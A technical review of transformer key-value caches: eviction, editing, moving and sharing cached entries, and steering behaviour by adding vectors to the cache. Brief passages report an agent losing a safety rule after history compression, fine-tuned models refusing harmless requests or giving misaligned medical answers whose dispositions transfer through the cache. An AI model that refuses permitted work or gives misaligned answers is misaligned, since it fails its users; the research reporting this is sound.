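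A direct question might still retrieve the fact after its influence has faded during an unrelated passage. Predicting the Wikipedia passage doesn't require knowing the weather in Paris. If a question about the weather followed, its query could match the key for "raining" and give that entry a large weight, as happens when retrieval heads find one sentence in 50,000 tokens. Xiang's theorem holds for any continuation, including such a question, so retrieval must eventually fail too if the model's scores stay within fixed limits. But the theorem guarantees this only at lengths far beyond those tested.

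### Deleting an entry

Deleting an entry is a more direct way to measure its influence on a later token. Suppose a head's output is *o* and one entry has weight *a* and value *v*. Without this entry, the rest of the sum is *o* − *av*. The remaining weights add up to 1 − *a*, so the softmax scales them up by 1/(1 − *a*). The new output and the change are

$$o' = \frac{o - a v}{1 - a}, \qquad o' - o = \frac{a\,(o - v)}{1 - a}$$

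For example, let *o* = (1, 1), *a* = 0.2 and *v* = (5, 0). The change is 0.25 × (−4, 1) = (−1, 0.25), so the new output is (0, 1.25).

The attention weight alone is a poor measure of how much an entry matters, because deleting an entry whose value equals *o* does not change the output, even if its weight is large. The formula also explains why deleting an attention sink can do so much damage. If the sink has a weight of 0.9 and a value near zero, removing it makes the output about ten times as large.

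Zhang, Gurses and colleagues (2026), in *DropKV*, give the corresponding formula for a set *J* of deleted entries:

$$o' - o = \frac{\sum_{i \in J} a_i\,(o - v_i)}{1 - \sum_{i \in J} a_i}$$

The terms in the sum can cancel, so if two entries have equal weights and values on opposite sides of *o*, deleting either one alone would change the output but deleting both would not. Finding the set of a given size whose deletion changes the output least is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case efficiently. Zhang and colleagues therefore score each entry separately and delete those with the lowest scores. On sets small enough to check every combination, this typically changed the output by at most 16% more than the best possible choice.

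These formulas are exact for one head and one query, but they do not measure an entry's whole influence, because a changed output also affects higher layers and every entry computed afterward. Deleting an entry does not remove what it has already contributed to later entries, so the deletion can have a small effect even if the entry was important earlier.

### Which entries can a system drop?

Many systems routinely delete entries to save memory, which is called cache eviction. According to the survey *Towards Efficient Large Language Model Serving* (2026), most of these systems keep the entries for the latest tokens, a few attention sinks and a small number of entries that have received much attention. A model's performance after eviction shows how many of its entries it needed, at least for the task tested.

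Kim and Park (2026), in *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction*, compared several ways of choosing entries. Their own method, PRKV, follows attention over several steps, so an entry counts as important if other important entries attend to it. It also takes the length of the entry's value into account. KeyDiff, an earlier method, ignores attention and keeps the entries with the most distinctive keys. The table gives the average score on the 16 long-text tasks of LongBench:

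| Entries removed | Llama-3.1-8B, PRKV | Llama-3.1-8B, KeyDiff | Qwen3-8B, PRKV | Qwen3-8B, KeyDiff | Gemma-3-12B, PRKV | Gemma-3-12B, KeyDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4 | 45.4 | 47.3 | 47.3 | 49.8 | 49.8 |
| 50% | 47.5 | 45.7 | 48.9 | 38.6 | 47.5 | 40.4 |
| 75% | 44.4 | 41.4 | 46.3 | 29.2 | 43.3 | 31.4 |
| 90% | 36.9 | 34.5 | 37.6 | 20.6 | 35.8 | 22.8 |

With PRKV, removing half of the entries did little harm, but removing 90% lowered scores by 8 to 14 points. Which entries were removed mattered much more in Qwen and Gemma than in Llama.

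PRKV raised the scores of Llama and Qwen by about two points when it removed half of the entries. Bui and colleagues also report cases in which eviction improves accuracy. Their explanation is that irrelevant entries dilute attention, so removing them leaves more weight for useful ones. Their system learns which entries to keep partly by training on next-token prediction, so some of its gains may come from that training. PRKV involves no training, so its result is better evidence for the dilution explanation.

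Most entries lose their direct use fairly quickly. Bui and colleagues recorded the 256 top-ranked entries for each query in Qwen3-VL-4B, using dialogues of 16,384 tokens with text and images. In one head, 13.8% of entries were still in some query's top 256 at least 4,096 positions later. The heads differed widely, and a few accounted for most of the long-range use.

But an entry that gets little attention now may be needed again. *LazyEviction* (2025) found that more than 90% of tokens in reasoning tasks lost attention and later regained it. Some of them held intermediate results that the model used again several steps later. Eviction methods that worked well on other long texts did worse on long reasoning because they had already deleted such entries.

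*G-KV* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined the same problem in a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. The study divided the last 512 tokens of the model's answers to mathematics problems into four windows and listed the entries that each window attended to most. The last window's list differed from each of the earlier ones, especially when the lists were short. When each list covered 55% of entries, the three earlier lists together included nearly 95% of the entries in the last. Three random selections of that size would together cover about 91% of all entries, so this overlap is weaker evidence of recurring attention than the 95% figure suggests.

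Liao and colleagues' eviction results are more convincing. They added a memory of past attention to the usual score, so that an entry was not evicted just because it received little attention for one period. With room for only 512 entries, this improved other methods by 5% to 20%.

Attention from the prompt's own tokens also does not reliably predict what the model will use when it writes its answer. *PeekKV* (Go and Park, 2026) ranked heads by how strongly they attended to a single position while the model wrote its answer. The ranking at the last prompt token correlated with this ranking at 0.58, compared with 0.77 for the ranking at the first generated token. In programming tasks, where the first generated token was often only formatting, the correlation was 0.41 at that token and 0.77 at the first token with actual content.

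Go and Park therefore wait for that token, then score each entry with the deletion formula before deleting any. With 1.5% of the cache, Llama-3.1-8B kept 95.9% of its full accuracy on LongBench. With PRKV and 10% of the cache, the same model kept about 81%. The two tests may differ in other ways, but a likely reason for the gap is that Go and Park choose which entries to delete after the model has begun to answer. The deleted entries could still matter for a different question. On RULER, which tests whether models can find specific items in long texts, Go and Park's method needed 10% of the cache to keep 95.7% of the accuracy.

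A system that cannot predict which entries it will need can keep a way to recover the ones it deletes. *Towards Efficient Large Language Model Serving* concludes that eviction works better when a system can recall deleted entries or merge them into similar ones. In *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026), two speech models that kept only a window of recent entries fell to the lowest quality score within about 20 minutes. A method that permanently kept an early anchor in the cache held their quality steady for an hour.

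Instructions that rarely apply are especially at risk. A rule against deleting files may get no attention for thousands of tokens, until the agent is about to delete one. *The Horizon Gap* makes this point about systems that compress an agent's history, which can drop a safety constraint if they select for what the current task needs and the constraint does not come up again until the agent violates it.

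## What happens when cached entries are edited or moved?

A system can correct cached entries or reuse them in another text instead of deleting them. Suppose an agent rereads a long prompt on every turn, and an order's status near the beginning changes from "pending" to "shipped". The entries before the status are still right, but every entry after it may depend on the old value. Recomputing all the later entries is reliable but slow, so researchers have looked for faster ways to repair them.

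### Editing one field

Li, whose order experiment suggested that models store conclusions after the field, also compared several repairs on eight such decisions. Qwen3-8B had to answer immediately:

| Repair | Correct decisions | Share of the prompt recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old cache | 0.00 | 0% |
| Refresh the field only | 0.00 | 0.6% |
| Recompute the tokens whose entries change most | 0.13 | 14.5% |
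| Append a correction | 1.00 | 12.0% |
| Refresh the field and append a correction | 1.00 | 12.6% |
| Move the field to the end of the prompt | 1.00 | 5.2% |
| Recompute the whole prompt | 1.00 | 100% |

Refreshing only the field fails because the decision depends on the later entries. Recomputing all of those entries works, but recomputing only some is less reliable. The method in the third row, which follows an earlier system called CacheBlend, got about one decision in eight right. Li also tried recomputing the tokens with the largest effect on the decision. About four were enough for Qwen3-8B, but 64 were too few for Qwen3-4B. Li identified these tokens by patching, and a server would need a way to find them that takes little compute.

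The appended correction is a single line near the end of the prompt that gives the new value and states that it overrides any earlier one. The model computes this line's entries with the rule already in the cache, so they can hold the new conclusion. The old entries stay in place, but the final token can also attend to the new ones. The exact wording hardly mattered as long as the line gave the new value, though telling the model to disregard its earlier conclusion and re-evaluate lowered the probability of the right action to 0.81.

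Appending a correction leaves the earlier text unchanged, so a server can keep reusing the cached entries for the long opening of the prompt. In a test with simulated traffic and a policy of about 8,000 tokens, the cache hit rate was 98.5% with appended corrections and 1.0% when the new value replaced the old one in the text. Moving the field to the end also allows this reuse, but the developer must know in advance which fields will change.

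Li also tested whether errors build up when a field changes on each of 28 turns and the system only appends corrections. The decisions matched those from a full recomputation of the same text 79–99% of the time, depending on the model. Li reports no systematic decline, because agreement changed by at most 0.01 per turn. But a steady decline of 0.01 per turn would lower agreement by more than 0.25 over the whole test.

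Refreshing only the field works when the model reasons in writing before it answers. On Qwen3-8B, this raised the share of correct decisions from 0.00 to 1.00. Each reasoning token has its own query, so when the model checks the status again, it reads the refreshed entry. It can then write down the new status and what follows from it, which adds new entries to the cache. A model that answers immediately can't take this step.

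The edit may postpone work rather than reduce it. In one recorded run, Qwen3-8B wrote 926 tokens of reasoning after a field-only edit, compared with 249 with a fresh cache. The method is also less reliable in some models. When Li changed a fact in a stored user profile, refreshing one token led to the right decision 92% of the time in Qwen3-1.7B and 98–100% in three larger Qwen3 models. In Llama-3.1-8B, appending a correction worked better than refreshing the token.

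### Editing the weights instead

Researchers can also change what a model does by editing its weights. ROME makes a small change to one MLP matrix so that the model associates a subject with a new fact. LoRA trains small additional matrices while leaving the original weights frozen. Li used both on Llama-3.1-8B to make it refuse to cancel the order, then tested eight other orders that really were pending and ten unrelated decisions:

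| Method | Changes the decision | Time per edit | Other pending orders affected | Unrelated decisions affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refresh the field and append a correction | Yes | 0.11 s | 0% | 0% |
| Refresh the field only | No | 0.07 s | 0% | 0% |
| ROME | Yes | 5.6 s, plus 11.6 s of preparation | 100% | 50% |
| LoRA | Yes | 3.1 s | 100% | 50% |

All requests to a model share its weights, but each request has its own cache for its own text. The effect on other pending orders also follows largely from the setup, because Li trained the LoRA version to refuse even though its prompt still gave the status as "pending". That training gave the model no basis for treating other pending orders differently. The comparison shows that weights are a poor place to store facts about a single request. It isn't evidence against editing weights to change lasting facts, and Li's version of ROME passed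 a standard test of such an edit, which changes the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome.

### Moving a passage

A system may also want to compute the entries for a passage once, such as a refund policy, and insert them into many different prompts. The system then has to re-rotate the keys for their new positions. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *PatchKV*, give the correction:

$$k_{\text{new}} = R(p_{\text{new}})\,R(p_{\text{old}})^{-1}\,k_{\text{old}} = R(p_{\text{new}} - p_{\text{old}})\,k_{\text{old}}$$

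Here *R*(*p*) is the rotation for position *p*. Undoing the old rotation and applying the new one is the same as rotating once by the difference. For example, if one pair of numbers in each key rotates by 0.01 radians per position, moving the passage from position 0 to position 1,000 means rotating that pair by a further 10 radians in every key. Re-rotation corrects the position exactly, but it cannot add the information that the passage's entries would have contained if they had been computed with the preceding text in place.

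Li tested this on twelve models with up to 70 billion parameters by comparing two sets of logits (the model's scores for each possible next token), one computed after a passage was moved and the other after a full recomputation. Their cosine similarity was 0.90 to 0.999, where 1 means the two sets are proportional. This measure is lenient. In the 28-turn test, the similarity stayed at 0.987 or above even though up to 21% of the decisions differed.

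Tests of whole answers are more informative. Li tested models on 1,540 questions about long conversations, computing the conversation's cache entries separately and then moving them into place. Accuracy differed from that of full recomputation by at most 1.5 points in three Qwen3 models and was 2.7 points lower in Llama-3.1-8B. Six models also made 97–100% of software tool calls correctly when using moved instructions.

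These results depend on re-rotating the keys. In the experiments with user profiles, decisions matched those from full recomputation 78% of the time when Li re-rotated the keys and 18% when the keys kept their old rotation. The entries had the same content in both cases, so the difference comes from position alone.

The first token of a moved passage needs further repair, because it may have become an attention sink when the model processed the passage alone. In the full prompt, it would have been an ordinary token in the middle of the text. Recomputing only this token in its new place raised the logit similarity in Llama-3.1-8B from 0.94 to 0.994. Li attributes the problem to the missing earlier text, but the rest of the passage was also computed without that text, so the unwanted sink probably explains much of the problem.

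### Facts that refer to each other

Repairing the first token is not enough when a decision depends on a link between passages. Li gave Llama-3.1-8B a user profile in which one line specified which setting governed a request and another gave that setting's value. The model's decisions agreed with full recomputation 76% of the time when both lines were in one separately computed block, but only 46% of the time when they were in different blocks. Splitting two unrelated facts caused a drop of only 4 points, although Li measured this on a different model, Mistral-7B.

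When the model processes both lines together, the entries for the second line can record that this is the setting that matters. If the model processes the lines in separate blocks, no entry records this, and the model has to connect the lines when it answers. The final token could attend to both lines, so the low agreement suggests that the model cannot easily combine them in one step.

A passage's position in the prompt matters for a similar reason. Li compared placing the user profile before a conversation with placing it after, using full recomputation and written reasoning on Qwen3-4B. The two orders did about equally well with a 2,000-token profile, but with a 32,000-token profile, putting the profile first was 16 points more accurate. Conversation tokens can take in information from the profile only if the profile comes first.

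In *Knowledge Packs*, Pustovit (2026) tested joined caches on 200 questions that require linking facts from different paragraphs. Qwen3-8B answered 84.0% correctly when it processed all the facts in one pass. Accuracy was 78.0% when Pustovit computed two caches separately, both starting from position 0, and placed them side by side. It was 84.5% when the model processed the second set of facts with the first cache already in place.

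Pustovit attributes the 6-point loss to the incorrect positions. But the third method also lets the second set's tokens attend to the first, so it performs the same computation as a single pass, in two stages, and the two scores differ by half a point, or one question. The 6-point loss could therefore come from the wrong positions, from the second set's tokens not attending to the first, or from both. A test with separately computed but re-rotated caches would help distinguish these causes.

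Even the special tokens around a passage affect its cached entries. In another of Pustovit's tests, accuracy on 500 questions fell from 65.2% to 59.2% when the cached facts lacked the tokens that normally surround a system message.

### Choosing what to recompute

A system can recompute a small share of the cached entries and reuse the rest. The tokens it needs to recompute are evidence of where the important information is.

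Teng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InfoFlow KV*, studied documents that a model had processed separately before receiving a question. They score each document token *j* by the total attention it receives from the *M* tokens of the question:

$$s_j = \sum_{i=1}^{M} a_{ij}$$

The model then recomputes the 15% of tokens with the highest scores, this time with all the documents available. Teng and colleagues compared this with CacheBlend and with EPIC, which recomputes tokens at fixed places such as the start of each document. The table gives Qwen3-14B's scores out of 100 on three sets of questions that combine facts from several documents:

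| | 2WikiMQA | MuSiQue | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recomputation | 51.6 | 37.2 | 59.2 |
| No recomputation | 11.6 | 10.1 | 30.6 |
| InfoFlow KV | 50.2 | 33.9 | 59.5 |
| CacheBlend | 43.3 | 27.7 | 57.4 |
| EPIC | 37.0 | 24.8 | 54.4 |

EPIC's results confirm that recomputing the cached entries at the start of each passage helps a lot, but choosing tokens for their relevance to the question helps more. The attention scores used to choose those tokens are useful only if they reflect the tokens' final positions. When Teng and colleagues numbered each document from zero during scoring and placed the question close behind it, the 2WikiMQA score fell from 50.2 to 44.6. Processing the documents separately did no harm on NarrativeQA, which asks about stories and where the model scored 20.8 without any recomputation and 16.5 with full recomputation.

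Yang and colleagues studied what happens when an agent edits the middle of its context, for example by replacing old material with a summary. The long unchanged text after the edit keeps cache entries that reflect the old version. They compared these entries with freshly computed ones in three models. The cosine similarity between cached and fresh values was 0.68–0.75 just after the edit and 0.97–0.99 at the far end of the text. Re-rotated keys were more similar, at 0.90–0.94 near the edit and above 0.99 at the far end.

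PatchKV recomputes a window of tokens just after an edit, along with the 1.5% of the remaining tokens that received the most attention in the old context. In one test, it recomputed about 9% of tokens. The system produced its first new token 2.5 to 3.9 times faster than one that recomputed everything after the edit.

The distant tokens appear to matter more than the window. Leaving out the window lowered scores by 1 to 2 points, which could be chance, while leaving out the high-attention tokens lowered them by 3.5 points on average. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues restored the exact entries for selected blocks. The model's continuation was exactly right in 81–87% of cases when they restored only the window, and in 95–97% when they also restored the high-attention blocks. Adding the same number of random blocks instead, or more blocks near the edit, made little difference.

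The entries that change most are thus often not the ones the answer depends on. This also helps explain the weaker results of CacheBlend, which selects tokens by how much their entries change. Attention is a better guide, but PatchKV takes it from an earlier use of the text and could miss tokens that only a new question makes relevant.

Selective recomputation worked much better in these two studies than in Li's experiments, probably because the old entries were less misleading. As *RelaxKV* (2026) explains, a recomputed token attends to fresh entries where they exist and to old ones everywhere else. Old entries from documents processed in separate runs lack information about the other documents but contain nothing false about them. After an order's status changes, however, the old entries can hold the wrong decision, and recomputed tokens can pick it up again by attending to them. Mao and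 colleagues' results with an outdated cache also suggest this.

Old entries can even be useful if the edit only shortens the text. On one set of questions, GLM-4-9B scored 9 points higher with PatchKV than with full recomputation. Yang and colleagues suggest that the reused entries preserved evidence that the summary had left out.

### Caches passed between agents

Some systems use caches as messages between agents. *When Less Latent Leads to Better Relay* (Li, An and Du, 2026) describes LatentMAS, in which four copies of a model act as planner, critic, refiner and judge. Each of the first three passes its whole cache to the next, and only the judge writes text. *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication gives 94% CacheBack* (2026) notes that some of the entries have no corresponding token, because the agents also reason in steps that produce a vector instead of a word. *Agent Primitives*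 (2026) joins caches in a similar way, adjusting their positions and using the same model for every agent so that each can use the others' entries.

Better results with such a system do not prove that the receiving agent uses what the cache says. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, tested this by swapping caches between examples. The sender read four made-up pairs of names and words, and the receiver had to say which of the four names went with a given word. Only the cache could tell it the answer. They ran the test on LatentMAS and two other systems, each with Qwen3-8B as the receiver. KVComm sends the entries of selected layers, here 11 of 36. *Cache-to-Cache* (2025) uses a trained network to convert one model's cache for use by another. The percentages of correct answers were:

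| Cache received | LatentMAS | KVComm | Cache-to-Cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the right example | 100.0 | 31.6 | 23.0 |
| From another example | 11.1 | 22.6 | 22.7 |
| With irrelevant pairs | 24.3 | 23.8 | 21.3 |
| All zeros | 1.8 | 24.3 | 6.0 |

Guessing would be right 25% of the time. With LatentMAS, the receiver clearly read the pairs. When it got another example's cache, about 64% of its answers followed that example's pairs, so it did worse than guessing. KVComm transferred a little of the information, and Cache-to-Cache transferred none that the test could detect. *Cache-to-Cache* reports accuracy 3.1–5.4% higher than when models exchange text, and Cheng and colleagues do not dispute those gains. Part of the rationale for Cache-to-Cache is that different models understand the same input differently, and sharing that understanding is different from delivering facts the receiver has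 never seen.

On ordinary benchmarks, where the receiver also gets the question as text, the content of the LatentMAS cache made almost no difference. Qwen3-8B solved 93.68% of a set of school mathematics problems whether it had the right cache or one from a different problem. On medical questions, the wrong cache lowered accuracy by 0.4 points, whereas a cache of zeros lowered it by 14.7. A key of zeros gets a score of 0 and still takes some attention weight while its value contributes nothing, so zeroing a cache is different from removing it. A large loss from zeroing therefore does not show that the receiver was using the cache's content.

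Li, An and Du shrank these messages by keeping only 10–20% of the entries for each agent's prompt, along with all the entries from its reasoning steps. Accuracy on nine benchmarks stayed fairly close to that of the full cache, and was higher on some mathematics and programming tasks. They conclude that usefulness to the next agent matters more than the amount of information kept. But they used Qwen3-4B on ordinary benchmarks, where Cheng and colleagues found that even giving this model another example's cache lowered its score by at most 1.5 points. The results may therefore be weak evidence of how much information the remaining entries hold.

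An agent that compares other agents' answers depends more on how its cache was built. In *When KV Cache Reuse Fails in Multi-Agent Systems*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used Llama-3.2-3B as a judge to choose the best of four candidate answers. In one setup, the judge reused the cache entries computed by the agent that wrote each candidate, with corrected positions. On a set of general-knowledge questions, accuracy was 49.0% with reuse and 45.1% with full recomputation, but the judge picked the same candidate under both methods in only 31% of cases. On school mathematics, accuracy fell from 71% with recomputation to 12% with reuse.

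Liang and colleagues then recomputed the entries for the general-knowledge questions but blocked attention from each candidate to the earlier ones. Accuracy was 43.8%, and the judge made its original choice 29% of the time, close to the 25% expected from choosing at random. The judge therefore seems to rely on some comparison with earlier candidates that is stored in the entries for later ones. Some of the changed choices may not matter, because when several candidates give the same answer, the choice between them is arbitrary.

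## Can behaviour be steered by adding vectors to the cache?

Researchers can edit cache entries to change how a model behaves, as well as the information it has about a text. For example, they can make it reason before it answers. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called cache steering, which adds steering vectors to the cache once, after prefill.

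### How cache steering works

1. The researchers write pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contain worked examples followed by the same question. In the positive prompt the examples include reasoning written by GPT-4o, and in the negative prompt they include only the answers.
2. They run the model on both prompts and record the keys and values at the last token in every layer. This token usually belongs to the formatting that opens the model's reply, such as a line break.
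3. They subtract the negative vectors from the positive ones and average the differences over 100 to 400 pairs.
4. To steer a new prompt, they run prefill as usual, then add the averages to the key and value saved at the same formatting token in every layer.

With *N* pairs and chosen strengths *c*ₖ and *c*ᵥ, the edit in each layer is

$$k^* = k + \frac{c_k}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl(k_n^+ - k_n^-\bigr), \qquad v^* = v + \frac{c_v}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl(v_n^+ - v_n^-\bigr)$$

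A model normally predicts the first word of its answer while it processes the last prompt token, so editing that token's cache entry after prefill would not affect that word. Belitsky and colleagues therefore append a neutral token, such as another line break. The model processes this token after the edit, so the whole answer can depend on the edited entry.

### What an edit does inside a head

Suppose a later token gives an entry the attention weight *a*, and the head's output is *o*. Adding a vector *u* to the entry's value changes the output to

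$$o' = o + a\,u$$

Adding *u* to the entry's key changes its weight to *a′* instead, where

$$\frac{a'}{1-a'} = \frac{a}{1-a}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{q\cdot u}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad o' - o = \frac{a'-a}{1-a}\,(v - o)$$

For example, suppose a cache entry has attention weight 0.25 and value (4, 0), and the other entries' values have a weighted average of (0, 4). The output is then (1, 3). Adding (4, 0) to the entry's value changes the output to (2, 3). If a key edit instead triples the entry's odds from 1:3 to 1:1, its weight rises to 0.5 and the output becomes (2, 2).

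Adding a vector to a cached value moves the head's output in the same direction at every later token, by an amount that depends on the attention weight. The effect of adding a vector to a cached key depends on the query, so the same edit can raise the entry's weight for one token and lower it for another. *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026), which edits keys to emphasize parts of a prompt, shows that a key edit is equivalent to adding a term to the attention scores.

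Belitsky and colleagues use a key strength of zero in nearly all the settings they list for their main experiments, so their results are mostly evidence about value steering.

### Results on reasoning tasks

Belitsky and colleagues tested six models with 360 million to 8 billion parameters. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, steering raised Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy from 74.3% to 79.3%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, steering lowered the same model's accuracy from 68.5% to 67.2%, while adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised it to 71.6%.

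The other two sets test common sense (CSQA) and everyday physical knowledge (PIQA). Averaged over the six models, the changes from the unsteered accuracy, in percentage points, were:

| | ARC-Challenge | GSM8K | CSQA | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompt | +1.1 | +1.8 | +0.5 | +2.3 |
| Activation steering | +0.7 | +0.6 | −0.5 | +0.4 |
| Cache steering | +2.6 | +0.1 | +1.0 | +1.6 |
| Cache steering and prompt | +2.0 | +2.4 | +0.7 | +3.2 |

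Cache steering beat the unsteered model in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and task, but it beat the step-by-step prompt in only 13. When the models sampled their answers instead of always choosing the most likely token, cache steering beat the unsteered model in 14.

The effect on the form of the answers was much larger. SmolLM2-360M's average answer on ARC-Challenge grew from 22 tokens to 315. On GSM8K, most models' answers hardly changed in length, probably because the models already reason through such problems without being prompted to, as Belitsky and colleagues suggest.

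Steering the cache raised the larger Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy from 66.2% to 73.6% on a subset of the MATH problems, while the step-by-step prompt lowered it to 62.7%. On the harder science questions of GPQA Diamond, steering raised accuracy from 40.4% to 45.0%, or nine more correct answers out of 198, and the step-by-step prompt produced the same score.

The activation steering in the table is contrastive activation addition (CAA), which adds a vector to the residual stream at one layer for every new token. Cache steering did better than CAA in 19 of 24 cases. However, Belitsky and colleagues tuned the number of prompt pairs and worked examples for cache steering but fixed both for CAA, so some of the difference may come from tuning.

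Cache steering is also faster per token than activation steering. On one H100 processor, it took about 10 milliseconds per token, the same as the unsteered model, while activation steering took about 15. But it made answers longer. Llama-3.2-3B generated 285 tokens on average with cache steering, 181 with the step-by-step prompt and 160 with neither.

Belitsky and colleagues describe the method as robust to its settings, based on tests with Llama-3.2-1B on ARC-Challenge. The unsteered model scored 53.7%, and the main steered result was 55.0%, a gain of 16 questions. Accuracy ranged from 53.1% to 55.7% with the number of pairs and from 52.4% to 55.8% with the number of worked examples, and it fell below 52% at value strengths above 8. These changes are not catastrophic, but some settings did worse than no steering, and accuracy varied across settings by more than the main gain from steering.

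In another experiment, Belitsky and colleagues tried to transfer five styles of reasoning to SmolLM2-360M. The model's answers had the intended form 95% of the time for both numbered steps and chains of cause and effect, 90% for analogies, 35% for a strategy followed by its execution, and 15% for deductions with labels in brackets. For the strategy style, many answers repeated the word "Strategy:" in a loop, which the researchers attribute to excessive steering strength. The test used only 20 questions and measured the form of the reasoning, not whether it was correct.

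### Values, keys and layers

Pustovit tested keys and values separately. The steering vectors came from 30 pairs of code examples, one careful about errors and the other careless. Adding the differences to keys as well as values left only 27% of outputs coherent at a strength of 1. Adding them to values alone made Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B write more defensive code, meaning code that checks its inputs and handles errors. The scores, on a scale from 0 to 9, were:

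| Layers steered (values only) | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 1.47 |
| First third | 1.20 | 1.33 |
| Middle third | 1.93 | 2.27 |
| Last third | 0.67 | 1.47 |
| All | 1.93 | 2.47 |
| None, but with the examples as text in the prompt | 3.67 | 3.80 |

The middle layers account for all of the gain in Qwen and most of it in Llama. In both models, steering every layer produced about 43% of the gain from putting the examples in the prompt. The test had only 15 programming tasks. In a second test at the same steering strength, Qwen's score rose only from 0.40 to 1.27.

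Pustovit attributes the failure of key steering to rotary encoding, because subtracting keys from different positions mixes position with content. This explanation is plausible, but Pustovit did not test it by undoing the rotation before subtracting. Belitsky and colleagues' prompt pairs may have the same problem, since the prompt with reasoning is longer, so its last token is at a later position.

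Multiplying a key by a positive number avoids this problem because it leaves the key's direction unchanged. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, multiply the keys of instruction tokens by 100 and find that this works better than scaling their values. At every token, the method compares the model's predictions with and without the edit. It accepts the edited model's token only if the unedited model gives that token at least half the probability of its own most likely token. Otherwise, it halves the number of edited layers and tries again.

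On IFEval, a test of following instructions, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 77.5% to 81.8%. Scaling keys at random positions in the prompt raised it to 79.2%, so part of the gain may not depend on emphasizing the instructions.

Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, instead scale values to make a system instruction override a conflicting user instruction. After prefill, they estimate how much each instruction contributes through each head to the first predicted token. In heads where the user's instruction contributes more, they multiply the system instruction's values by 3.5 and the user's by 0.25. Unlike changing the attention weights, this leaves the contributions of all other entries at that head unchanged.

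In one set of conflicts, Llama-3.1-8B followed the system instruction 6.8% of the time without steering and 83.5% with value scaling. Attention steering reached 58–79% across the tests and took 2.4 times as long per token as the unsteered model, while value scaling took 1.01 times as long. But value scaling requires knowing which parts of the prompt conflict. When Zeng and colleagues scaled the values for the whole system and user messages instead, accuracy on the general-knowledge test MMLU fell from 66.1% to 57.6%.

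Strong steering can also make the model worse at using facts in its cache. Pustovit gave Qwen3-8B cached facts and steered it toward a formal style. At a strength of 0.7, its answers became slightly more formal and accuracy stayed at about 73%. At a strength of 2, accuracy fell to 40.5%. When Pustovit supplied both the facts and the style instruction as text, accuracy was 77.5% and the answers were more formal than at a strength of 0.7.

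### Does a single edit avoid compounding?

Belitsky and colleagues argue that cache steering is more stable than activation steering because its effects do not compound. Activation steering changes the residual stream at each new token, and when it does so at several layers, the changes build on one another. In cache steering, editing a cached value in layer 1 cannot change the same token's value in layer 2.

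This is correct for the edited token but not for the tokens that follow it. The next token reads the edited value in layer 1, which changes its residual stream and therefore the query, key and value it computes in layer 2. It also reads the layer-2 edit there, so the effects of all the edited layers combine in its residual stream. It then caches its own altered keys and values, which later tokens read along with the edited entry.

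Belitsky and colleagues acknowledge that the effect spreads to later tokens. *Look Before You Reason* (2026), whose method scales cached values in a vision-language model, also notes that a value edit can alter later attention through the residual stream.

The effect of an edited cache entry could grow over the course of an answer. Suppose each new token puts 10% of its attention weight on the edited entry and 50% on earlier answer tokens, once there are any. If those tokens pass on their own shift in full, the first token shifts by 0.1 times the added vector and the second by 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15 times. Later shifts level off near 0.2, twice the first, but a real model's other layers could strengthen or weaken the effect. As the answer grows, attention is also spread over more tokens, which reduces the edited entry's weight, while the words already written make the model more likely to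 continue in the same style.

Experiments confirm that a one-time edit can be too strong. In Pustovit's coding test, all of Qwen3-8B's outputs were coherent at a strength of 2, but only 20% were at 3. Llama-3.1-8B's outputs stayed coherent at 3, but only 27% were coherent at 7. Zeng and colleagues found that scaling values in every head, not just the selected ones, raised the share of outputs with repetitive loops from 0.02% to 0.29%. None of these studies measured the shift from token to token, so the failures could come from the shift compounding or from an initial edit that was too large.

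Kang and Kim's results suggest that no single strength suits a whole answer. With a fixed strength, editing one or two layers helped slightly, but editing more layers caused a steep decline. Checking each token avoided this decline but lowered throughput by about 16%. Their edit scales keys by a very large factor, so the result may not apply to small edits to values.

### Which behaviours can the cache carry?

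Cache steering seems to change a model's style more reliably than its accuracy. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) found a similar difference when they fine-tuned three models with LoRA on 12 tasks and had each original model write answers using its fine-tuned version's cache.

Response habits, such as always writing in German or refusing harmless requests, mostly transferred to the original model. Broader dispositions also transferred substantially. After training on bad medical advice, Qwen2.5-7B gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time. The original model gave them 4.8% of the time when all its cache entries came from the fine-tuned version, and never with its own cache. New abilities, such as extracting records in a set format, mostly did not transfer.

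The last prompt token had a particularly large effect on dispositions, which may help explain why it is a good place to add a steering vector. Formatting and system-prompt tokens that were the same in every training example were also influential. Loos and Eberle suggest that fine-tuning may act like learned steering, activating behaviour that the original model can already produce. But models trained with higher learning rates or full fine-tuning relied less on their caches.

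### Adding entries instead of changing them

Researchers can also add new entries without changing the existing ones. If a new entry with value *v* receives weight *a*, the head's output changes from *o* to (1 − *a*)*o* + *a v*.

In *Memory Inception*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) computed such entries from a written description, for example of a personality trait, and made them available only to selected heads in a few layers. They scored each method on a personality questionnaire by taking the change in the target trait and subtracting unwanted changes in other traits. For Llama-3.1-8B, the added entries scored 0.775, an ordinary prompt 0.645 and CAA 0.185. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the prompt scored highest at 0.355, followed by the added entries at 0.270 and CAA at 0.115.

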